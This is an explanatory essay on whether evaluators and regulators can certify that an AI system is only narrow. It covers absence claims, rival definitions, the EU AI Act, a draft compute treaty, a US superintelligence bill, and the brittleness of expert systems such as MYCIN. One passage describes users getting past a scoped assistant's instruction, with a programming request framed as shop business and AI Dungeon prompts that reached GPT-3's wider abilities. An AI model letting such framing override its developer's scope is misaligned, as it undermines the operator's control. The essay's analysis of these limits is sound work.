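# Certifying That a Narrow AI System Lacks Broader Capability

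## What does it mean to certify that an AI system is only narrow?

A narrow AI system is one that its developer builds and offers for a single declared task, or a small set of them, such as spotting tumours in scans or playing chess. A system with general competence can do many different kinds of task, including kinds it was not built for. For most of the field's history, people could tell the two apart easily, because a chess program plainly could not draft a letter. That became harder when developers began to build single-purpose products from large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can translate, summarise, write code and answer questions. Such a product may do only one job but contain a model that could do hundreds.

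In a certificate of narrowness, an evaluator would vouch that a system can do its declared job and little else. The "little else" part is an absence claim, which is a statement that a system cannot do something, given a stated amount of effort to make it do so. Supporting an absence claim is different from showing that a machine can do something, which evaluators have long done. How far they can support one depends heavily on the kind of system they are evaluating.

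### Three systems with one job each

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections. A doctor using a program like this types in answers to questions about a patient and the laboratory results. The program then lists the bacteria that probably caused the infection and recommends a treatment. It draws every conclusion from a rule base, a set of if-then rules that people wrote by hand.

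A speech transcriber takes in a recording and outputs the words as text. It is a learned model, meaning that its behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training process fitted to data. Suppose its developer trained it from scratch, starting with random weights and using only recordings paired with their transcripts.

The last system is an assistant on a shop's website. A customer types a message and gets a reply about products, deliveries or returns. The developer took a general language model, which the shop did not train, and put a standing instruction before every conversation telling the model to deal with the shop's business and politely decline anything else.

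Each of the three systems has a declared scope, which is the set of inputs, tasks and conditions the developer says it is meant for. The three declared scopes look equally narrow. A customer of the shop and a doctor at the terminal would both say they are using a tool for one purpose.

### Doing the job well, and doing nothing else

Ordinary testing examines what a system does within its declared scope. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, use the example of an algorithm that detects a rare disease. Everyone agrees that a good algorithm would find the disease in people who have it and raise few false alarms in people who do not, among the patients doctors will use it on. Testers therefore measure precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that the algorithm catches. For the transcriber, they would count the wrong words.

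None of these numbers measures what the system can do outside its task. A transcriber that gets 97 words in 100 right might have no other skill, or several that nobody has looked for, and its error rate would be the same. Testers also have no obvious population to sample, because "everything other than transcription" is not a group from which they can draw cases, as a hospital's patients are. Scores on tests of broad skills are also harder to interpret. Jo and Wilson point out that a single question in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, may require factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning together, so a score does not show which of them the model has.

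It is also difficult to show that a system lacks a capability because a test records only performance, which is what the system does on one occasion under particular conditions. A capability is what the system could do under conditions that bring the skill out, so a test can miss it, just as a dinner in Lisbon won't reveal that a guest speaks Portuguese if she stays silent. Success is therefore decent evidence that a capability is present, provided the tester has ruled out luck and memorised answers, but failure is much weaker evidence that it is missing.

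Jo and Wilson put this in the notation of educational testing. In the classical theory, an observed score φ is the sum of a true score θ and a random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error averages out to zero, so a person who sits enough parallel versions of an exam ends up with an average close to θ. For AI systems, Jo and Wilson argue, testers need extra terms:

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

Here s(x) is the shift caused by the wording of the question, r(h) the shift caused by settings such as the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words, and g(c) the shift caused by context, including any standing instruction. These shifts are systematic, so repeating the test under the same conditions does not remove them. In the shop assistant, g(c) may outweigh all the other terms. If the assistant is instructed to decline anything unrelated to the shop, it could score near zero on a programming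 test whatever the value of θ, and repeating the test a thousand times under that instruction would still give scores near zero.

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training to get past such shifts. The meaning of any claim that a capability is absent depends partly on how much elicitation the tester did.

### The model and the system around it

The instruction in the shop assistant also raises the simpler question of what exactly the certificate covers. The model is the set of fitted weights together with the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that uses them. The system is the model plus everything the developer has put around it: the standing instruction, filters on what goes in and comes out, and perhaps a connection to the database of orders. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025)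 describes a test subject in two parts. The first is its identity, which covers its architecture, name and version, and whether it is a base model or has been trained further. The second is its operating context, which covers how the tester reached it (through a bare programming interface or through the finished product), the settings, the tools, and the budget of queries or text.

That framework fits the problem of narrowness well, although it was written to describe evaluations in general. "The assistant on this website, version 4, reached through the chat window" and "the language model that the assistant runs on" are different subjects, so a finding that the website assistant lacks a capability does not carry over to the model. The distinction hardly matters for the medical program, because removing the question screen leaves the same medical rules. For the shop assistant it is the whole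 difficulty, because a supplier who changes the standing instruction replaces the system that the evaluator tested, even though the model stays the same.

### Three claims of rising strength

Absence claims differ in what the person looking for the extra skill is free to change. Three strengths are worth separate names.

The deployment claim is that the system does only its job in normal use with normal users. Logs of real conversations can support this claim. The input claim is that nobody can get the system to do anything else through its inputs alone, however cleverly they choose them. This covers anything a user can type, say or upload to the product, but not changes to the system itself. The modification claim is that nobody can get the system to do anything else even with modest retraining or added tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The developer or anyone who holds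 the weights can attempt such changes.

Each claim includes the weaker ones, since a person who may retrain a model may also just type into it, and a person who may type anything may also type what an ordinary customer would. The modification claim needs to specify how much retraining counts as "modest". With no limit, an engineer could overwrite the transcriber's weights completely and produce a different model, so the claim would be false of almost any system that learns. A usable claim would state, for example, the number of training examples and the hours of training on a stated kind of computer.

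The shop assistant could easily satisfy the deployment claim and fail the input claim. Suppose that for six months customers ask about shoe sizes and late parcels, the assistant answers them, and an auditor who reads ten thousand of the logged conversations finds nothing outside the scope. Then a customer writes that he is choosing between two laptops and, to help him decide, would like to see a working program that sorts a list of names, with an explanation of each line. The request looks enough like shop business for the model to comply, and it ends up teaching him programming. The audit missed this ability because the logs, though accurate, covered only what customers had happened to ask for.

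*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) describes a similar case. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, customised the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found prompts that gave them access to GPT-3's other abilities. One game on one older model doesn't show how often such scoping fails, but it does show that it can fail. Uuk and colleagues attribute the failure to the open-ended interface, which suggests that a developer might do better by restricting it. If the shop assistant could only choose among two hundred replies that the staff had written in advance, the input claim might well hold for the system, even though the underlying model remained general. The modification claim would still fail as soon as someone removed the list.

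The other two examples are less clear-cut than they look. The medical program can only output what its rules produce, whatever a doctor types, so the input claim looks strong. The modification claim depends on whether writing new rules counts as a modest change. The transcriber outputs text whatever sound it receives, which limits what a user could extract. But its weights may well encode more about a voice than the words, such as the speaker's accent, and a little fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) might let a user extract that too. The declared scope is not enough to tell whether it would.

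### Rival definitions of "narrow"

People disagree about what a narrow system is, although all this assumes a shared definition. They disagree even about the models for which a certificate would matter most.

The most common definition of narrow AI is based on the range of tasks a system can do. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines narrow AI as AI that developers deliberately train for one task or a small set of tasks and must retrain for new ones. It treats generality as separate from intelligence (competence at mental tasks) and autonomy (acting without supervision), so a chess engine can be both superhuman and narrow. It lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as general-purpose. The essay advocates against building machines that combine high levels of all three properties, but its use of "narrow" and "general" is close to ordinary usage.

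Counting the tasks a system can do is an unreliable way to show that it is narrow, because the total depends on how tasks are divided. Uuk and colleagues, writing while the European Union's AI Act was still in draft, considered setting a threshold number of distinct tasks above which a system is general. They looked at existing lists that regulators might use. One American catalogue of occupations has 19,500 task statements, and a coarser version has about 300 work activities. On the longer list, "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are separate tasks. A transcriber that handles forty languages does one task or forty, depending on the list. Regulators would also need a standard of performance, because counting everything a system could do in principle includes too much. A crude autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, only badly. Uuk and colleagues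 warn that any threshold will give developers a reason to stay just below it or to understate what their systems can do.

Some writers therefore prefer to treat breadth as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, contrasts two schemes. Morris and colleagues (2023) used two levels of breadth, narrow and general. In reply, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the either-or and proposed five levels, the fifth being a system that can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks. A scale would let an evaluator certify that a system sits no higher than, say, the second level, but the evaluator would still be claiming that the system lacks the breadth of the levels above.

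A different approach focuses on how well a system learns new skills. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, taking into account what its makers built in, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase it as much as they like with hand-written knowledge or more training data. Chollet describes four levels of generalisation. Programs at the lowest level do not generalise at all. Those at the second handle new examples of a familiar task, those at the third handle unforeseen situations across a broad field, and those at the highest can take on entirely new kinds of task. The transcriber belongs at the second level. A chatbot whose engineer wrote an answer for every possible query,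 and by extension the medical program, does not generalise beyond what its makers specified.

Language models are harder to classify. Chollet distinguishes the process that produces skills, such as a training algorithm, from the frozen network it produces, which he calls a skill program. A language model with fixed weights seems to be a skill program, however many skills it has. Yet such models also pick up tasks from a few examples in a prompt, which looks like acquiring new skills. In 2019 Chollet put the neural networks of the day on the second rung and allowed that later methods might reach a higher one. That judgment is now dated, but the learning still has to be measured, and the same paper proposed a set of puzzles called ARC for this purpose. On this definition, the number of things a model can do does not prove whether it is general or narrow.

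*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) gives another definition, under which a system is narrow if a human has to adapt it whenever a change in its circumstances calls for a change in its behaviour. Someone must rewrite the prompt, retrain the model or connect a new source of documents. Since people adapt today's large pretrained models this way, Kriuk concludes that they are "(mostly) narrow", and says they may be both very capable and very narrow. The monograph is an independent work without experiments, and it is useful here because it clearly states a position that sounds perverse at first but is consistent once one accepts the definition.

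Kriuk also offers a graded measure, the adaptivity index:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of choices people must make to fit the system to a new task, h_max is the number for a hand-tuned specialist system, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. Suppose a language model needs three choices where the specialist needs fifty, and performs 90% as well. Then α is 0.94 × 0.9, or about 0.85 out of 1. The model would rank as highly adaptive on the index, but it would still be narrow under the definition because a person made the three choices.

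So Aguirre would call the language model behind the shop assistant general and Kriuk would call it narrow, while under Chollet's approach the answer depends on measurements of how it learns. The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Kriuk mentions a program that solves one family of equations and tunes itself to each new equation in that family. Because nobody has to adapt it, it isn't narrow by his definition, though few programs handle a narrower range of tasks.

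A supplier could obtain an honest statement that the shop assistant's model is narrow in Kriuk's sense, and show it to a buyer who worries that customers will use the assistant to write malicious code. Both would be using the word "narrow" correctly, but the buyer is worried about the range of tasks the model can do and how little effort it takes to reach them. To address that worry, an evaluator has to write down the definition, the strength of the claim and the exact system, and rely on the word "narrow" as little as possible.

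## Who would rely on such a certificate?

A buyer can ask the supplier what it means by "narrow", but a regulator has to work with the words of a law. Several laws and proposals now attach consequences to how broad a system is. In the European Union, breadth determines which developers must give regulators documentation. Under one draft treaty, it could determine whether anyone may train a large system. Under a bill before the US Congress, a person who builds a system that is too capable across too many fields could go to prison for up to 20 years.

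### The European Union's proxy for generality

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts special duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It doesn't specify how many tasks, so the problem of how to count them remains.

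The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will interpret those words when it enforces the Act. The Commission concluded that it could not feasibly list the tasks and capabilities that make a model general, so it chose a criterion that developers can check more easily. Its indicative criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

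A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. A chip that performed a thousand trillion of these every second would need about three years to reach 10^23, which is a 1 followed by 23 zeros. The number of operations needed to train a model grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data. By a common estimate, a language model needs six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it trains on, so a model with a billion weights would reach 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical for models of about that size trained on large amounts of data. It had proposed a different value in its public consultation, based on smaller models that academic groups and non-profits had trained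 purely for research, but later decided that those models did not represent the market the Act was meant to regulate. The threshold therefore reflects what companies were building in 2025 rather than a finding that generality begins at 10^23 operations.

The other half of the criterion rests on the European Commission's view that no other kind of output brings as wide a range of abilities as language, which a model can use to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission is less sure about image and video generators, which tend to do fewer things, but includes them because they can still produce very varied pictures.

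A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that falls short of it still counts as general-purpose if it is in fact general. A small model trained unusually well with 10^22 FLOP could be an example of the second kind, though the guidelines' worked examples include no such case. They do include many large models that are too narrow to count. One is a transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. It produces text, so it meets the criterion, but it is out of scope if it can competently do nothing except transcribe. The Commission takes the same view of models that sharpen low-resolution images, fill in damaged pictures, read text aloud or compose songs.

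These examples are conditional, and the Commission does not explain how anyone would find out that the transcriber can only transcribe. A certificate would have to support this absence claim. The chess example is easier because a chess model trained with 10^24 FLOP produces moves, which are neither language nor pictures, so it fails the output half of the criterion whatever other skills it has. An inspector can see what kind of output a model produces, but because the transcriber produces text, the inspector also has to find out what that text could contain.

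The AI Act's definition applies to a model's abilities "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The shop assistant's standing instruction is therefore almost irrelevant. The underlying language model remains general-purpose, and its provider keeps its duties. To qualify for an exception, the provider would need at least the input claim, about the bare model rather than the product. It is less clear whether the provider would also need the modification claim. Neither the definition nor the transcription example mentions retraining, so a provider could argue that skills which appear only after fine-tuning do not count. The guidelines bind nobody outside the Commission, which expects to assess each case on its facts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

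Providers first assess their own models, and only the European Commission enforces these duties. A provider above the threshold that claims an exception will presumably have to explain why, while a provider below it can rely on the criterion until somebody shows that its model is general. The Commission names no test for either purpose, although it leaves open the option of using benchmarks later. The closest it comes is an example of a sound-effects generator that can also produce speech, but only of low quality, because the content does not stay consistent over a brief conversation. A tester could at least check for that consistency.

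These questions have recently become more important in practice. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A law can also define narrowness at the level of the product. A US Senate draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn defines an AI chatbot as a service that takes open-ended input and produces responses its developer did not fully determine in advance. The definition excludes a service that gives only contextual replies and is "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose". This exclusion seems meant for products like the shop assistant, but "unable" requires the input claim, which an assistant that is only instructed to decline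 other topics may not satisfy. The customer who got a programming lesson by asking about laptops would be evidence against the shop. The version that picks from two hundred prepared replies would fall outside the definition of a chatbot, because its developer wrote every response in advance.

### A treaty that counts operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system. Developers could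 train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would need the coalition's approval, and its authorities would monitor the training. The coalition would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP.

The lower limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and neither limit depends on what the system is for. The Commission's hypothetical transcriber would be exactly at the treaty's ceiling, and a slightly larger one would be illegal to train unless an exception applied, even though it might have none of the general-purpose duties in Europe. Scher and colleagues set the limits low on purpose. They argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They point out that some near-frontier models in 2025 were only a little above their ceiling, and estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning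 model, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Better algorithms and data also mean that the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, so a fixed limit becomes more permissive over time, though the coalition could change the limits.

Inspectors would verify the limits by finding AI chips, tracking new ones and monitoring what their owners do with them. The drafters argue that this is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Inspectors also wouldn't have to make any claim about capabilities, because they would count operations in the same way for a weather model as for a chatbot.

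Exceptions would change this, and the treaty draft provides for them in areas such as self-driving vehicles and medicine, where a prohibition would cause the greatest loss of useful tools. But "medicine" describes how people use a system, while the treaty limits how they train it. A developer could train a language model on all the medical literature, plus a great deal of other text to help it read that literature well, and offer it only to hospitals. The result would be a medical product containing a general model, much as the shop assistant is a retail product containing one.

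An exception for a large medical model would therefore need a demanding version of the modification claim. The organisation that trains the model keeps the weights, and in the case the treaty is most concerned with, that organisation is a government or has a government's support. It would have the engineers, chips and motive to modify the model. The certificate would have to convince a rival government, which would want to know what the model could do after a few months of further training. A finding that the model does nothing except medicine when a doctor types into it would not reassure that government. Scher and colleagues write that the United States and China do not trust each other, and that each must be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction.

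For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the burden falls on the developer, who needs permission before training. There is no system to test at that point, so an evaluator could examine only the planned data, design and kind of output. Test results could support a later decision to let the developer continue or to release the model, but not the first permission.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

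On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced that they would introduce a bill on artificial superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill, which they introduced on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), gave it long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

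The bill matters here mainly for how its sponsors define what they want to ban. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), applied almost the same phrase to its own list of characteristics. But in the sponsors' press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, superintelligence "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", and the words about easy modification are missing. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, similarly reports the bill's definition as a system that beats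 human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

The difference would matter a good deal to a developer. If the modification phrase applies, the developer needs the modification claim, and "easily" needs a stated limit just as "modest" did. The easiest way to modify the shop assistant is to delete its standing instruction. If the underlying model matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, the assistant would then count as superintelligence, even if it discussed only shoes with the instruction in place. Without the phrase, the shop could at least argue that the law should judge the assistant as it stands, and the input claim might be enough.

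In another respect, the bill demands much less than the AI Act. A developer in Europe who wants the transcriber's exception has to show that the model cannot competently do a wide range of tasks, and an ordinary language model from several years ago would not qualify. To stay outside this part of the Sanders-Casar definition, the developer needs to show only that the system falls short of humans across most fields. A transcriber with a few unexpected skills would easily meet that test. The claim that a system lacks an ability is easier to support when the ability is enormous, because a system that had it would be hard to mistake for one that did not.

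The definition also covers any system, narrow or broad, that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed this part because legislators would not have to predict the technical details of a dangerous system, according to *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber. This part gives testers little guidance, though, because nobody can safely run the test that would settle whether a system has this capability.

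Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill includes no exemption for narrow systems. These systems fall outside the ban because they don't meet the definition of superintelligence, and most would fall outside the pause because they are below its compute threshold, which Stan gives as 10^25 operations. The pause would apparently still apply to a single-purpose system above that threshold. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of its potential for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

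Developers of advanced systems would carry the burden of proof under the new department. Roll Call reports that they would submit plans before development and need final approval before public release. The sponsors' summary leaves the review process to the department and does not specify a test. In a criminal trial, the prosecution would ordinarily have to prove that a system met the definition. Developers could therefore use a certificate of narrowness to support an application or as a defence at trial.

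### Whether to exempt narrow systems

The first argument for exemptions is that a compute limit without them would take away useful tools. The limit would apply to a large weather model just as it does to a chatbot, although people who fear superintelligence rarely worry about weather forecasting. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial capabilities among the drawbacks of their treaty. Exemptions could also influence what developers choose to build. If a hospital supplier faces the same restrictions whether it trains a general model or one that only reads scans, the law gives it no reason to choose the narrower model.

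A rule that covers too much may also fail to become law. Caleb Max heads an industry group that favours business-friendly AI legislation. In the TRT Haber report, he objected that some executives might say their systems had already crossed the Sanders-Casar threshold, and that the bill would then effectively ban AI. A workable exemption for narrow systems would answer part of that objection, but it would not help companies whose main product is a general model.

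The most serious argument against exemptions is that if inspectors can't tell a medical model from a general one, a developer could get an exemption just by calling a general model medical. Uuk and colleagues noted the temptation to understate what a system can do, and an exemption worth billions of dollars would add to it. A compute limit without exemptions is crude, but a developer can't avoid it by describing the product differently. Each exemption replaces a measurement that inspectors know how to make with a judgment about capabilities that they may not be able to check.

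Narrow systems can also be dangerous. Aguirre's definition would class a model that only designs pathogens as narrow, but few people would want to exempt it. The Sanders-Casar bill would address this by separately banning a list of "precursor characteristics". Roll Call mentions three: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A certificate that a system does only one job would not show that it lacks these characteristics, because that job might be on the list.

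Both sides could accept an exemption if someone could check it thoroughly enough, given the harm a mistake would cause. In Europe, if a transcription model had undetected broader capabilities, a regulator would lack some documents, and the Commission could reclassify the model once the capabilities were discovered. Under the treaty, in its drafters' view, a mistake could contribute to human extinction. The same evidence might reasonably satisfy an official in Brussels but fall far short of what a treaty inspector would need. In the TRT Haber report, Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, pointed to existing proposals for independent bodies that would verify AI companies' safety practices. Such bodies could plausibly check exemptions too. Instead of exempting narrow systems outright, a treaty authority could also extend its approval and monitoring to those above the ceiling.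 If inspectors misjudged a system's scope, they would then still be monitoring the chips and could order the developer to stop.

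## Why did expert systems fail to extend beyond their domains?

An exemption for narrow AI systems depends on someone being able to recognise them. The least disputed examples are the expert systems that researchers and companies built in the 1970s and 1980s. These programs applied a specialist's knowledge to one kind of problem, usually through hand-written rules. Their builders often wanted them to be broader, and left detailed accounts of what happened when they tried to extend them.

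### MYCIN and its blinded test

MYCIN grew out of discussions between medical and computer science researchers at Stanford in 1972. Doctors often needed its advice before the laboratory had identified the bacterium. A consultation took about 50 or 60 questions, which the doctor answered in single words or stock phrases.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To decide whether a patient needed treatment for a particular organism, it looked up the rules whose conclusions mentioned that organism and checked their conditions. If a condition was unsettled, MYCIN made settling it a new goal and looked for rules about it. It asked the doctor for facts that no rule could supply. In a simplified teaching version of MYCIN, one rule applies when a blood culture contains a rod-shaped organism that is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and the patient has serious burns. The rule gives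 weak evidence, with a value of 0.4, that the organism is *Pseudomonas*.

The 0.4 is a certainty factor. It expresses how much the conditions should strengthen belief in the conclusion, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two rules with factors x and y favour the same conclusion, the combined factor is:

x + y − xy

Factors of 0.4 and 0.5 therefore give 0.7. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, explains that the program also had a threshold of 0.2, below which it stopped pursuing a possibility. Two rules with factors of 0.1 each combine to 0.19, so they could not by themselves put an organism on the list of likely causes.

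The best-known test of MYCIN appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) asked a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods to choose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a hospital resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

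Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions, which were presented in random order and a uniform format. The judges did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable, and the first two counted as approval. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

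| Prescriber | Approving ratings, out of 80 | Cases approved by most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

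MYCIN received 52 approvals and the best-rated Stanford specialist received 50, so the study is better evidence that the program matched the specialists than that it beat them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample. The judges also disagreed with one another. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin, but the other four judges preferred a combination of two drugs and marked penicillin as unacceptable.

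All ten cases were meningitis, so the ratings covered only the program's declared scope. However, its builders had already extended it successfully once, starting with blood infections and later adding rules for meningitis, a related subject that required the same kind of reasoning. Yu and colleagues note that the team evaluated the program again whenever they added an area of infectious disease.

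### Brittleness and the cholera patient

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, introduced the usual term for the general complaint about expert systems when he called them "brittle" in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He meant that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limits. These faults are separate, because a program could be hard to extend and still refuse every case it was not built for.

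MYCIN did not reliably refuse cases outside its domain. McCarthy described what happened when someone entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines. The program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the course ended. *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, explains that the damage to the intestines causes a fatal loss of fluid while the drug is working. MYCIN's rules led from facts about the patient to a recommended drug without predicting what would happen to the patient next.

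McCarthy also entered a sample of amniotic fluid from a male patient, and MYCIN accepted it. *Major Lessons from This Work*, written by MYCIN's builders, reports this and adds that people with no medical training, including one of the builders, had found similar errors through ignorance.

How much this mattered depended on the user. McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with home computers. Some thought it would, if somebody kept the rules up to date. Others thought the program was nowhere near usable because it gave no warning of its limitations. McCarthy acknowledged that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea, and that programmers tend to underestimate their users. The builders already recognised the underlying fault. In *Research on Expert Systems*, Buchanan (1981) listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations"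 among the technology's characteristics.

MYCIN's answer to the cholera case was a confident recommendation, in medical language, for a disease it could not manage. Such answers make it harder to establish how narrow a system is. An evaluator who counted the diseases for which MYCIN gave a plausible answer would overestimate its competence. Assuming that it would stop at the edge of its declared scope would also be a mistake, because the evaluator would then underestimate the harm it could do.

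### One reasoning program for several subjects

MYCIN's designers kept the medical rules separate from the program that applied them. They could therefore remove those rules and reuse the program, which they called EMYCIN ("essential MYCIN"), with rules about another subject.

One of the first results was PUFF, which interprets lung function tests. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) report in *PUFF* that a small experimental version with 64 rules was working well on a subset of lung disorders within a few months. The version that the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco put into daily use grew to 400 rules. It had interpreted more than 4,000 cases since 1979, and physicians accepted about 85% of its reports unchanged.

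SACON moved further from medicine, advising engineers on how to set up a complicated program that simulates stress in structures such as bridges and aircraft wings. The program took about a year to learn to use well. Bennett and Engelmore (1981) report in *Experience Using EMYCIN* that SACON had 170 rules and could choose among 36 types of analysis. In a sample consultation about the wing of a Boeing 747, it asked for the material, dimensions, weight and expected loads, then recommended a method that allowed for permanent deformation of the metal. The same article describes CLOT, a prototype for diagnosing bleeding disorders. A third-year medical student quickly supplied the expertise for its 63 rules, which no specialist had yet refined.

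These projects show that the reasoning program was more general than MYCIN itself, but each new system was still limited to what its own rules covered. MYCIN's rules on meningitis did not help PUFF interpret a breathing test, and SACON's builders had to write the structural engineering rules from scratch.

*Major Lessons from This Work* describes the reasoning program's generality as "strongly bounded". The program suited problems in which a user supplies one fixed set of facts and the program weighs the evidence for conclusions on a prepared list, but not planning or monitoring a patient whose condition changes. Even in MYCIN, the builders had to write special procedures for choosing a combination of drugs, because the choice had to satisfy many constraints at once. They abandoned EMYCIN for other designs in two later medical programs, VM and ONCOCIN, which needed tight control over the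 order of events.

PUFF also succeeded partly because of its subject. Aikins and colleagues point out that the data came from a single laboratory, were already on a computer, and could be interpreted without any other large body of knowledge. MYCIN's results, by contrast, often suffered because it lacked knowledge of its patients' other diseases. Even so, most of the changes that physicians made to PUFF's reports added a comparison with the patient's earlier visits, which the program could not represent.

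### Trying to cover all of internal medicine

INTERNIST-I, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine, a much broader field than MYCIN's. Jack Myers, an expert in internal medicine, worked on it with the computer scientist Harry Pople and others. The program stored a profile of each disease and compared the profiles with a patient's symptoms and test results, whereas MYCIN relied on chains of rules.

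*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987) describes how the program scored each finding with three numbers. The first recorded how often the finding occurs in a disease, and the second how strongly it should make a doctor suspect that disease. The third weighted the finding by its clinical importance, so that massive bleeding counted for more than mild back pain. The program could also group diseases that competed to explain the same findings and leave others for later, which helped when a patient had two illnesses at once.

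By 1981 the profiles covered about 500 diagnoses, or roughly 30% of internal medicine, according to figures Pople gave Buchanan. Myers had worked on them full-time for more than ten years, with help from several colleagues and students. At the same rate, the remaining 70% would have taken more than twenty more years. Buchanan added that the team had chosen breadth over depth and used fairly shallow links between diseases and their signs.

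This shallowness limited the programs. Schwartz and colleagues found that programs of this type coped badly when a disease took an unusual form or changed over time, and that they could not allow for the way one disease or an earlier treatment alters the signs of another disease. CADUCEUS, the successor Pople planned, was meant to reason about the causes of a patient's findings. Schwartz and colleagues report that causal programs in general were too slow for practical use, even on the fast computers of the day, because they explored each case in detail. Researchers responded by having a program try shallow associations first and examine causes only when those failed.

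In 1987 Schwartz and colleagues concluded that no AI program could yet act as a reliable consultant across a wide range of medical problems. They saw a more modest use for INTERNIST's database as a reference work. A doctor could look up how often a sign occurs in a disease, or get a long list of possible diagnoses to check that nothing had been overlooked. The project had therefore produced a body of medical facts that was broad for its time, but the program could not use them with a specialist's judgment.

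### The cost of staying in one domain

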